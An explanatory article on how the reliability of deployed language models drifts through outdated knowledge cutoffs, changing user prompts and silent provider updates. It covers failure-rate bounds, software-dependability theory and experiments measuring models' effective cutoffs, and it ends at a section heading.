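# How deployed language models drift as the world, their users and their versions change

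## What can change after a language model is released

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Training fixes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Companies test the model, then offer it to the public as a chat assistant or sell access to it for use inside other software. People go on citing the test results for months or years. In that time, the facts, the users and the software around the weights can all change. Drift is any change after testing that can move the true failure rate away from the measured one.

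In this example, which is invented except for the change of Prime Minister, a British advice charity sets up an assistant that answers questions about government and drafts letters to officials. In January 2026 the staff test it on 1,000 typical questions and find 20 bad answers, a failure rate of 2%. By December Britain has a new Prime Minister. Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer (Associated Press, *Andy Burnham prepares to take office as U.K. prime minister*, 2026) and took office on 20 July 2026 (British government, *The Rt Hon Andy Burnham MP*, 2026). At first only the charity's caseworkers could use the assistant, but it is now open to the public, who write longer and vaguer messages. Someone has also rewritten the system prompt, the standing instructions that the software places before every conversation, to get shorter answers. Nobody has repeated the test, and the charity's website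 still gives the failure rate as 2%.

### What the 2% refers to

The 2% is a reliability estimate, meaning a measured failure rate, with its uncertainty, for a given system on a given mix of inputs. If the 1,000 questions were independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3% to 3.1%. That interval accounts for chance in which questions the staff drew, but not for anything that happens after January.

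Software engineers tied reliability to how a program is used long before language models existed. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, adopt the American standards institute's definition of software reliability as the probability of failure-free operation for a specified period in a specified environment. The environment includes the operational profile, which describes the inputs a system receives in use and how often it receives them. The same program can be reliable for one group of users and unreliable for another because they encounter different faults. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a classic study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults were of a kind that surfaced on average once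 in 5,000 years of use. Such faults hardly matter until someone uses the program in a way that triggers them.

For a system that gives one fixed answer to each input, Zhao writes the failure probability as a sum over all possible inputs. With a date *t* on every part, it looks like this:

$$F_t = \sum_x P_t(x)\, O_t(x, f_t(x))$$

*P(x)*, the operational profile, is the share of requests that take the form *x*. *f(x)* is the system's answer, and *O* is 1 if that answer counts as a failure and 0 otherwise. When a language model's answers to the same request vary, *O* is the chance of a failure on *x*. The charity's test estimated *F* for January. That estimate holds for December only if *P*, *f* and *O* have not changed, or if their changes happen to cancel out.

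Zhao wants reliability claims to state these things openly. The paper's sample claim, for a customer-support assistant, specifies the customers, the version of the service, the unit (one conversation about a billing dispute) and how severe a failure has to be to count. It sets an illustrative ceiling of 2.5% on the upper confidence bound and limits the claim to a stated period and stated amounts of change. The charity's website gives a number without any of these other details.

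### Three sources of drift

Each part of the sum can move while the other two stand still.

The correct answer to a question can change. Suppose a caseworker had used a model copied onto a laptop with no internet connection, and asked it every morning who the Prime Minister was. The answer "Keir Starmer" would have been right at the start of July and wrong at the end, although the model's weights and the question were the same. The handover came after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data hold little or nothing.

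A model's cutoff can mean either of two dates. In *Choosing a model*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes the last date of the training data from the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these were July 2025 and January 2025. Some Anthropic documents give only one of the dates. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the comparison table in *Claude Fable 5.1* lists February 2025, the reliable date, while the help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists July 2025. Buying a newer model would not necessarily help the charity, because Anthropic gives June 2026 as the cutoff for all four models in its latest line-up, and Burnham took office after that.

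Prompt shift is a change over time in the mix of requests users send. Suppose the charity's assistant fails on 1% of short factual questions and 6% of long personal ones. Caseworkers sent them in a ratio of 80 to 20, which gives the 2% overall failure rate. If the public sends them in a ratio of 30 to 70, the rate rises to 4.5%, even though the facts and the software haven't changed. In a real test recounted by Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. The weighted average is about 87% for users who send nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second, and about 59% for users who do the reverse. These mixes are hypothetical, as were those in the original work.

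A model's accuracy can change when the same question is formatted differently. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. That was an extreme result on prompts containing worked examples, and it doesn't show how often real users would use the formats that lower accuracy. Still, accuracy could drift if a new group of users asked the same kinds of questions in different formats.

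The system can change. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, on 13 March 2026 the company updated the part of GPT-5.4 that processes images, to fix a small bug. The model's name stayed the same, but a customer who sent the same pictures and questions on 12 and 14 March could have received different answers. OpenAI expected some uses to improve. An improvement is still drift, because the old estimate of the system's performance no longer holds.

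In less simple cases, the sources of change affect one another. A change to the system can correct a problem caused by a change in the world. For example, the system prompt of Claude Opus 5, quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, contains a notice about events after the training cutoff so that the model does not deny they happened. The test can also change. If the charity brings in stricter graders in December, its measured failure rate will rise even if the assistant is no worse, and Zhao warns against mistaking such a rise for a decline in the assistant. An unchanged test, however, can hide a real decline. Many organisations keep a regression set, a fixed set of test prompts that they rerun after each change to find what got worse. If the charity reruns its January questions with its January answer key, it will mark "Keir Starmer" correct even though that answer is out of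 date.

### Versions, aliases and hosts

Model names are a poor guide to which version of a system is running, and so to whether it has changed. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier, usually dated, such as `claude-haiku-4-5-20251001`. An alias is a model name that the provider can point at newer snapshots. The two can look alike. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias and `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot. OpenAI's `chat-latest` is an alias for the newest model in ChatGPT, and the changelog has four entries for it between 5 May and 6 August 2026, each with advice to use a different model for production work. Pinning means calling a named snapshot instead of an alias, so that the model should not change.

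Programs reach a model through an endpoint, an address where a provider or host serves it. Some hosts serve models made by other companies. For example, customers can call Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. These hosts can make their own decisions about filtering a model's content and when to retire it. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that Microsoft's Azure service applies a default content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own interface lacks, and that Amazon's retirement date for Claude 3 Haiku was 143 days later than Anthropic's. The same model name can therefore refer to different systems at different endpoints, so a test at one endpoint is only indirect evidence about another.

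### The layers of a served system

Abraham and Bucknall surveyed what providers disclose about changes and sorted the changes into three layers: the model, the system around it, and the interface people use to reach it.

The model layer consists of the model's weights. Further training changes them, and so does quantization, which stores them at lower precision to make the model cheaper to run. The hosting company Together AI says it serves OpenAI's freely downloadable model gpt-oss-120b in a compact format called MXFP4, while Groq, another host, serves the same model without disclosing the precision.

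Most of the moving parts are in the system layer:

- The system prompt. Anthropic gave Claude Haiku 4.5 one prompt in its chat apps on 15 October 2025 and another on 18 January 2026, as Willison (2026) noted in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. A chat user who tested the model that January could have tested either.
- Filters, which are separate programs that screen requests or answers and can block them.
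- Retrieval, where the software fetches documents or web pages and puts them in front of the model. If the charity replaces a leaflet in the folder its assistant searches, some answers will change.
- Routing, which decides which model handles a request. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it set up safeguards under which a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers queries on some topics. Moving the boundary of those topics would change what users get, with both sets of weights untouched.
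- The reasoning budget, meaning how much working-out the model does before it answers. Anthropic's default setting was "high" for Claude Opus 5 and is "medium" for Claude Opus 5.5, so a customer who upgrades without choosing a setting gets a lower one.

The software around a language model can change even when the model's weights stay fixed. Anthropic says the weights behind a given model identifier don't change, but that the router, the safety filters and the software that picks the output words can, occasionally with minor effects on behavior.

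The surface layer is whether people use the model through a chat product or through the programming interface (API) that lets other software call it. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to the prompt in its chat apps do not apply to the API. For its current models, the company publishes only one version of the prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. A researcher who tests through the API is therefore testing something different from what people use in the app, and cannot fully reconstruct the difference.

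A silent update is a change to any of this that affects behavior and that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and date. The fix to GPT-5.4's image processing was not silent, because OpenAI named the model and the day. But the model's name stayed the same, so a customer who never read the changelog would have noticed only the effects, if anything.

### Drift and chance

Some differences between January and December results are due to chance. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a good answer and, a second later, a bad one. Testing on a different random sample of questions adds more variation. If the charity's assistant had a true failure rate of 2% all year, two fresh samples of 1,000 questions would typically differ by about six failures, and a difference of twelve would not be surprising.

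Small tests make it harder to tell whether a model has changed. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, gave 25 programming prompts to several Claude models, three to five times each, and found that the same prompt could produce code that passed every check in one run and failed in another. They also saw a piece of database code from Claude Sonnet 4 pass all its tests one day and fail one the next, and suspected a silent change in the infrastructure. They may be right, but chance could easily produce the same pattern. Code that fails a check one time in five will still pass five runs in a row about a third of the time.

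A null test compares an unchanged model with itself to measure how much apparent change is noise. Only a difference clearly larger than this noise is evidence of drift. Developers can also reduce randomness by setting a control called temperature to zero. Abraham and Bucknall caution that this reduces variation within one snapshot but does not guarantee that the same snapshot will still be available next month.

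### Where small failure rates have to be shown in advance

The charity can tolerate some drift. If its failure rate rises from 2% to 2.05%, nobody will notice or be much worse off. In medicine or transport, people may have to show that failures are very rare before anyone relies on the system. For example, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe how standards for the systems that protect nuclear power plants use the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a system fails when it is needed.

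Suppose a hospital requires fewer than one dangerous error in 10,000 requests, and a test before release indicates that the system meets this limit. Later, 1% of requests are of a new kind, and the system makes a dangerous error on 5% of them. That adds five errors per 10,000 requests. The same shift took the charity only from 2% to 2.05%, but it puts the hospital's system at more than five times the permitted rate. A smaller drift is enough to break a stricter requirement, and detecting the breach takes more testing.

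Aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules about disclosing changes and evaluating again after them. Such rules need re-evaluation triggers, which are events or measured changes that oblige someone to test the system again. A new system prompt or a new group of users could be a trigger. A hospital can watch for both if the prompt and the users are its own, but it depends on the supplier to tell it about changes inside a hosted model. Abraham and Bucknall find that suppliers still have wide discretion over which changes to disclose.

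## What probability theory says about how long an estimate holds

The charity's 2% failure rate is for January, and nobody can work out December's rate from it alone. But someone who also knows how much the prompts, the system and the correct answers have changed since then can calculate an upper limit on December's rate.

### A ceiling on today's failure rate

Suppose graders mark every answer simply right or wrong, and each prompt *x* has one correct answer, $y_t(x)$, on date *t*. Let $f_t(x)$ be the system's answer, $P_t$ the operational profile and $R_t$ the true failure rate, with 0 standing for the day of the test. Then

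$$R_t \le R_0 + \mathrm{TV}(P_t, P_0) + \Pr[f_t \ne f_0] + \Pr[y_t \ne y_0]$$

where the last two probabilities are over today's prompts, meaning prompts drawn from $P_t$.

To derive this, take any prompt that the system gets wrong today. Either the system's answer has changed since the test, or the correct answer has changed, or the old answer was already wrong by the old answer key. If none of these were true, $f_t$, $f_0$, $y_0$ and $y_t$ would all be equal and today's answer would be right. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so over today's prompts

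$$R_t \le \Pr[f_0 \ne y_0] + \Pr[f_t \ne f_0] + \Pr[y_t \ne y_0]$$

The first term on the right is the old system's failure rate on today's prompts, marked with the old key. It differs from $R_0$ only in that $R_0$ uses the original prompts. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two mixes of prompts give to any one set of prompts. The prompts that the old system got wrong are one such set, so the first term is at most $R_0$ plus TV.

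TV is the share of traffic that has moved from some kinds of prompt to others. $\Pr[f_t \ne f_0]$ is the share of today's prompts that the current system answers differently from the tested one. $\Pr[y_t \ne y_0]$ is the share of today's prompts whose correct answer has changed. The last two are measured on today's prompts because the harm from a changed fact depends on how often people ask about it.

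The sum can overstate how much the failure rate has risen. Suppose 0.5% of the charity's December questions depend on who is Prime Minister, and the assistant has switched to the new name on all of them. The correct answers and the assistant's answers have both changed on 0.5% of prompts, so the ceiling rises by one percentage point even though the failure rate is the same.

For letters, where many wordings will do, the charity can count only the changes that would alter a grader's mark.

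### 3,000 tests and a new kind of request

Suppose a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a single failure. Its failure rate need not be zero, since a system that fails once in 10,000 requests would get through all 3,000 about three times in four. If the true rate is *q*, the chance of passing *N* tests in a row is $(1-q)^N$. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

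$$(1-q)^{3000} = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $3000 \ln(1-q) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small *q*, $\ln(1-q)$ is about $-q$, so *q* is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. More generally, after *N* tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*N*, which is known as the rule of three.

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, list the conditions that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, attaches to this calculation. The test inputs must have the same distribution as the inputs in use, the runs must be independent, the testers must be able to detect every failure, and there must be more than 100 tests with no failures. Detecting failures is fairly easy in a nuclear plant, where every simulated incident should shut the reactor down, but harder for a letter to a housing officer.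 If graders miss one failure in five, the bound after 3,000 apparent passes rises from 0.1% to 0.125%.

If 1% of traffic is of a kind that the tests never included, while the rest keeps its proportions and neither the system nor the facts change, the total variation distance (TV) is 1%. The guaranteed bound on the failure rate therefore rises from about 0.1% to about 1.1%, because the 3,000 test results can't rule out that the system fails on every request of the new kind.

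It would be odd if the system really did fail on all of them. With a failure rate of 5% on the new kind, the overall rate would be at most about 0.15%, and if the new requests were no harder than the old ones it would still be at most 0.1%. When only the prompts change, the exact change in the failure rate is

$$R_t - R_0 = \mathrm{TV}(P_t, P_0) \times (a - b)$$

where *a* is the failure rate on the traffic that arrived and *b* the rate on the traffic it replaced. The ceiling assumes that *a* is 100% and *b* is zero. When the charity opened its assistant to the public, half of its traffic moved from short questions to long ones, so the ceiling went from 2% to 52%. The true rate rose only to 4.5%.

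A few extra tests of the inputs that become more common can make the ceiling much more useful. Bishop and Povyakalo describe a system with five classes of input and 3,000 failure-free tests, only six of them from the rarest class. If 10% of the traffic moves into that class from the most common one, the 95% bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 4.0%, because six passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% on that class. An extra 300 failure-free tests of the rare class would have held the bound to 0.22%. By the same method, the system with 1% of new traffic needs 30 failure-free tests of the new kind to bring its bound back to about 0.1%.

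But someone has to notice the new kind of request first. Bishop and Povyakalo could take their classes from a list of incidents that a reactor's protection system must handle, but no such list exists for what people might type into a chat box. The charity can sort requests into "short" and "long" and measure how the shares change, but that measures only part of TV. If the long questions shift from parking fines to evictions, the shares may not change at all.

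### Comparing two versions on the same prompts

Changes to the system are easier to measure, because a tester can send the same prompts to two versions and count the differences. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a proposal for judging deployed systems by their costs and risks as well as their accuracy, define a drift statistic for consecutive versions:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[g_t(x) \ne g_{t+1}(x)]$$

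Here *g* is the type of outcome a version chooses for a request: answer, decline, pass it to a person or authorise an action. $\mathcal{D}$ is the mix of requests in use, though in practice testers estimate the statistic on a regression set. Suppose the charity's old version passed 30 of 1,000 test requests to a caseworker, and the new version passes on the same 30 and 20 others. Then *D* is 2%, and the staff have 20 requests to look at.

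Abbas and colleagues point out that a nonzero *D* may reflect an improvement. They also warn that *D* misses any change in an answer's content if the type of outcome stays the same. *D* would be zero between a version that answered every question about housing benefit correctly and a successor that answered them all wrongly, so they recommend scoring the answers for correctness too. Because *D* misses such changes, it can't replace $\Pr[f_t \ne f_0]$ in the ceiling.

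Comparing the full text of the answers overstates change, because nearly every answer will differ by at least a word even if the version is the same. Comparing marks is more useful, although it doesn't give the change in the failure rate. If an update corrects 15 answers in 1,000 and spoils 15 others, 3% of the marks change but the failure rate stays the same.

Comparing each version only with the one before can also mislead. Ten updates that each change 1% of outcomes can together change 10%, even though no single comparison looks alarming. The charity's estimate applies to the version it tested in January, so that is the version to compare with, provided somebody kept its answers. Even then, a fixed set of prompts will not show that users have started asking about something else.

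### The dependability engineers' argument

Dependability engineers, who assess the software in aircraft, trains and power stations, define a failure rate for a fixed system in a fixed operational profile. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) wrote that engineers could not yet use tests in one environment to predict a program's reliability in a new one, because nobody could measure how much more demanding the new environment was.

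Evidence doesn't carry over easily to a new version either. A bridge built to take heavy lorries can be trusted with cars. Software lacks this continuity because it fails on particular combinations of events, not simply under excessive load. Littlewood and Strigini saw no limit to how much a bad repair could increase the failure rate, and no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. In some large systems with a long history of repairs, the next repair was as likely to make things worse as better.

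Their other argument concerns very low failure rates. Suppose a program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, and an observer starts with no opinion about how reliable it is. Littlewood and Strigini calculated the chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failing as

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failure. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, someone has to observe a billion such hours first, which takes about 114,000 years. Some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft has to meet a limit of one failure in a billion hours.

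Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, they calculated that testers would wait, on average, over a million years to see one failure with a single copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They assumed that the chance of failure per input stays constant, and noted that if it varied during a flight, testers would have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest, a problem that drift also creates over months.

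Other engineers have disputed how far this argument goes. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. Some practitioners reject probabilities for design faults altogether. Others cite the infeasibility argument to defend certifying aircraft software without a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reviewed the debate twenty years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and disagreed with both groups. They wrote that they had never proposed a fixed limit such as one failure in 10,000. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing people can do, and faster computers had made very large simulated tests possible. With enough tests, the main doubts are about the test equipment and the scoring.

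That seems a fair description of language models. A company can run 30,000 prompts overnight, which is enough to support a claim of 0.01% if every answer is right. Marking 30,000 letters is slow, and so is making sure that they resemble what users send. The argument is also much weaker against a modest claim like the charity's 2%, which took 1,000 questions to test.

Live use gives realistic prompts, but collecting enough of them takes time. At 100 requests a day, 30,000 requests take 300 days, and the rule of three applies only if the users, the system and the facts don't change during that time. If they stay the same for only 30 days, the lowest upper bound on the failure rate that the charity can establish from its own traffic is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, even if the assistant never fails.

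### Carrying evidence across a change

Discarding all old evidence whenever something changes is safe but wasteful. IEC 61508 comes close to requiring this, since it accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) consider this too strict, arguing that small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do.

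They use a method called conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an assessor states in advance how probable every possible failure rate is, then updates those probabilities as results come in. Few assessors can defend such a detailed statement. In the conservative version, they commit to only a few claims, such as 80% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. The method then finds the lowest confidence that could result from any set of prior probabilities fitting those claims. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues had already applied it, in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, to replacing an old system with one that people believe to be better.

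To apply the old evidence to the new situation, the assessor needs a probability that the new situation is no worse than the old one. Salako and colleagues give examples of what could support this probability. After a bug fix, the assessor can look at how often fixes to similar systems have reduced reliability. When engineers add an independent monitor that can only trigger a safety action, the assessor has a logical reason to expect no new unsafe failures, although some could still occur.

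Reusing evidence from before a change can add only modestly to confidence after it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so they assume a 90% probability that summer is no worse. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the guaranteed confidence that the car fails in fewer than one scenario in 1,000 is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds less and less, because the assessor's initial beliefs cap what it can contribute. The car's software is the same in both seasons, and they leave software updates to future work.

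All these calculations treat the failure probability as constant within each situation. *Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) does the same when it uses past safe operation to support confidence in future operation. In this line of work, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes it, operators deploy vehicles in stages, and safe driving at each stage supports a prediction for a limited period ahead, called the "confidence horizon". The horizon limits how much driving people do at an uncertain but constant failure rate. It is not an expiry date for the reliability estimate, because it includes no forecast of when the rate will change.

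Independence is a further assumption, and Salako and Muhammad call it "only approximate, at best" for successive decisions by a vehicle. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Salako and Zhao found that when assessors doubt independence, more failure-free tests can eventually reduce their confidence in a bound. This can happen because a very long run of passes may mean either that the system is good or that each test was nearly a repeat of the one before. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses a simple protection system for a nuclear reactor to show that the reversal does not occur for a system that may have no faults at all. That exception does not apply to the charity's assistant, which has already failed 20 times.

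For a new snapshot of a language model, the main difficulty would be justifying the "no worse" probability. A higher average score on public tests is weak support, because a model can improve on average and still get worse at writing letters to housing officers. A record of how often past updates made that task worse would be better support, but few customers have one.

### Why the test alone gives no expiry date

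Suppose two charities get identical test results in January. Nothing changes at one charity all year, but the other's provider swaps the model on 1 February. Nobody could tell from the January data which charity should stop relying on its 2% estimate in February. More tests in January would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't help with this.

We can calculate how long the guarantee lasts if we assume a maximum speed of drift. For example, if a system has an upper bound of 0.1% and its owner can tolerate 0.5%, there is room for 0.4 percentage points of drift. If the three drift terms together grow by at most 0.1 percentage points a month, the guarantee lasts four months. At 0.01 points a month it lasts more than three years, and at one point a month it lasts about 12 days.

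Drift often comes in jumps, after events such as an election or a new snapshot, and we then have to assume how often those jumps happen. If serious changes arrive at random, once every six months on average, the chance of getting through *t* months without one is $e^{-t/6}$. That is 85% for one month and 61% for three. An owner who wants to be 95% sure that nothing serious has changed would have to test again after about nine days. That interval depends on the six-month average, which is invented for this example.

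The actual speed of drift has to come from data, and data from one setting may not suit another. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) gives each date its own distribution of inputs and correct answers, but consecutive dates can have the same one, so its mathematics allows for no drift at all. The researchers tested older kinds of machine-learning model on five collections of dated material, including news headlines and hospital records. Performance was on average 20% worse on material from after the training period. But they had deliberately chosen collections in which performance fell substantially and gradually, and the later material covered two years for satellite images and more than four decades for American school yearbook photos. The charity therefore couldn't turn that 20% into a monthly rate for its own assistant. It would need measurements of its own users' requests, its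 provider's changes and the facts that its answers depend on.

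## Experiments on knowledge cutoffs and outdated facts

To measure how out of date a model's knowledge is, researchers ask it questions that nobody could have answered before a particular date. They usually turn web search off, because search results would hide gaps in the training data.

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, selected 1,713 dated questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week. A typical one asks for the date on which the actor Adan Canto died, which was 8 January 2024. They threw out questions with predictable answers, such as the date of a yearly festival. Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 2, and its grades agreed well with those of two people on a sample of 500 questions. The researchers then used a statistical method to find the dates at which a model's average grade dropped abruptly. For five of the models,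 those dates compare with the stated cutoffs like this:

| Model | Cutoff stated by the company | Cutoff stated by the model | Drops in the average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 snapshot) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
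| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

GPT-4o's stated cutoff, the date the model itself gives, and the date its grades drop all agree, but gpt-oss-120b's grades drop for events starting ten months before OpenAI's stated cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's average grade was 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. A customer who read only the stated cutoff would expect the second drop but not the first. Asking a model for its cutoff is a poor substitute for testing it, since four of these five models gave a date earlier than the company's. Some models have no official date to check against. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), which compares what models know with what they claim to know, lists no public cutoff for DeepSeek-V3.2.

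Part of each drop in score comes from the models declining to answer. They were instructed to reply "I don't know" instead of speculating, and such replies score badly. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 29% of questions in its first period and 95% in its last. After its drop, gpt-oss-120b declined only 32%, and most of its other answers were wrong. The more cautious model would suit the charity better, because a caseworker can look up a missing answer but may not notice an outdated one.

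Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on data up to early 2023 and later added a smaller amount of newer material. That may be right, but their results show a drop in February 2023 for models from nine companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. It would be odd for all nine to have changed their data collection in the same month. The companies may share a source of web pages that has fewer pages from that point on, or the questions may get harder.

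### Old pages in new training data

A model trained on data up to 2023 can still have mostly facts from 2019. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version of that source that the model matches most closely. One model can have different effective cutoffs for Wikipedia, news and tax law. The paper gives the example of someone who asks for tax advice from a model with a stated cutoff of 2023, without realising that its effective cutoff for the tax code is 2022.

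To measure effective cutoffs, they took 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then calculated each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right)$$

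Here $p_i$ is the model's probability for the *i*-th token, given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4. A model tends to have lower perplexity on text that resembles its training data, so the month with the lowest average perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

RedPajama, an open model, had a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023 in its training data, but its perplexity was lowest on article versions from mid-2019. Its developers had published the training data, so Cheng and colleagues searched it for the cause. More than 80% of the Wikipedia articles in the data were versions from before 2023. Most of these came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. New releases of the archive contain many old pages, including old copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites.

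Developers try to remove duplicates, but their tools often miss copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. Removing duplicates can even make a model's effective cutoff earlier, as happened with one of the two versions of the Pythia models. The developers deliberately included three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020 in the first version's training data, and its effective cutoff is exactly that month. They removed the extra copies for the second version, which has an earlier effective cutoff because old web copies made up more of the remaining data.

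Training data also tend to hold little about the last months before a cutoff, because people keep writing about an event for years. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, found a pattern consistent with this. They wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about clinical guidelines that professional bodies had revised. Each question offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong options and "I don't know". Models chose the current recommendation less often when the guideline was more recent, but accuracy fell gradually, without a sharp drop at the cutoff. The researchers suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training text. Some correct answers about guidelines from after the cutoff may be guesses or come from earlier research that the guidelines later adopted.

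Because the boundary is so blurred, a question's date doesn't show whether a model knows the answer. *FutureBench* (2026), which tests how models use documents they are given, therefore first asks each question without a document. Its earlier questions stop at April 2024 and its later ones start in November 2024, which leaves out the months when it is most doubtful whether the models it covers know the answers.

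Researchers also disagree about what perplexity measures. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) compared perplexity dates for 13 models with the dates their training data ended, and found an average gap of 2.71 years. They came within 0.85 years using a method based on verb tense. They gave each model the words "In 2015 there", "In 2016 there" and so on, and noted the first year for which "is" or "will" became more likely than "was". For OLMo2-1B, a small model with training data up to December 2023, the verb method gave 2023 and perplexity gave October 2018.

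The verb method is clearly better for guessing when the training data end. But Cheng and colleagues traced the gap in the perplexity dates to old text in the data, so the gap is not simply an error. A model can use the right tense for 2023 and still reproduce a Wikipedia article from 2018, which is the bigger concern for the charity.

### Models that answer as of an earlier year

A model may give an outdated answer even when it has learned the current one. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) tested this on LLaMA 2, an open model from Meta with a cutoff of September 2022. They built 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, such as who most recently won a certain championship. Each question had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. They scored the model's replies out of 100 against the correct answers for each year, giving partial credit for overlapping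 words.

The largest version of LLaMA 2 scored highest against the answers that were correct in 2019, three years before its cutoff. It scored only 17.2 against the answers for 2022, but 55.9 when the researchers scored each answer against whichever year fitted it best, so it often gave an answer that had once been right. The 55.9 is somewhat too high, though. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2025) point out in *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering* that when the correct answer is a year such as 2022, any other year of this century gets about half marks.

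Zhao and colleagues then tried to get the model to give answers from 2022. Adding the words "as of year 2022, the answer is", along with five worked examples, raised its score from 17.2 to 27.4. Finetuning, meaning a little further training, raised it to 27.9. They trained on 5,000 questions with 2022 answers that the model already got right some of the time, and never mentioned the year. The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages, so the model couldn't have learned their answers during finetuning. Finetuning on answers from random years did not make the model's answers more current, so the 2022 training had apparently taught it which of its stored answers to use. Finetuning on answers from an earlier year, 2010, also multiplied the score for that year by up to 2.8.

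Govindan and colleagues got similar results without further training. They ran a phrase such as "2022" through LLaMA 2, recorded the numbers it produced at one point inside the network, and added a multiple of them at the same point while the model processed a question. A small version of the model had named Yoshihide Suga as Japan's current Prime Minister, but with this change it named Fumio Kishida, who held the office in 2022.

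Most chat services can do something simpler and put today's date in the system prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that this reliably changes the year a model states but often not the tense it uses. In a small model they had trained with such prompts, the stated year followed the prompt for 94.6% of 351 target years, but the year implied by its verb tenses did so for only 1.7%. In the largest recent model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 100% and 53%. Their target years ran from 1900 to 2250, which is a much harder test than moving a model forward by a year or two, and they tested grammar rather than facts. A date in the prompt did improve LLaMA 2's factual answers, so the charity should include one, but no realignment can retrieve a fact that was never in the training data.

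### Facts that expire at different speeds

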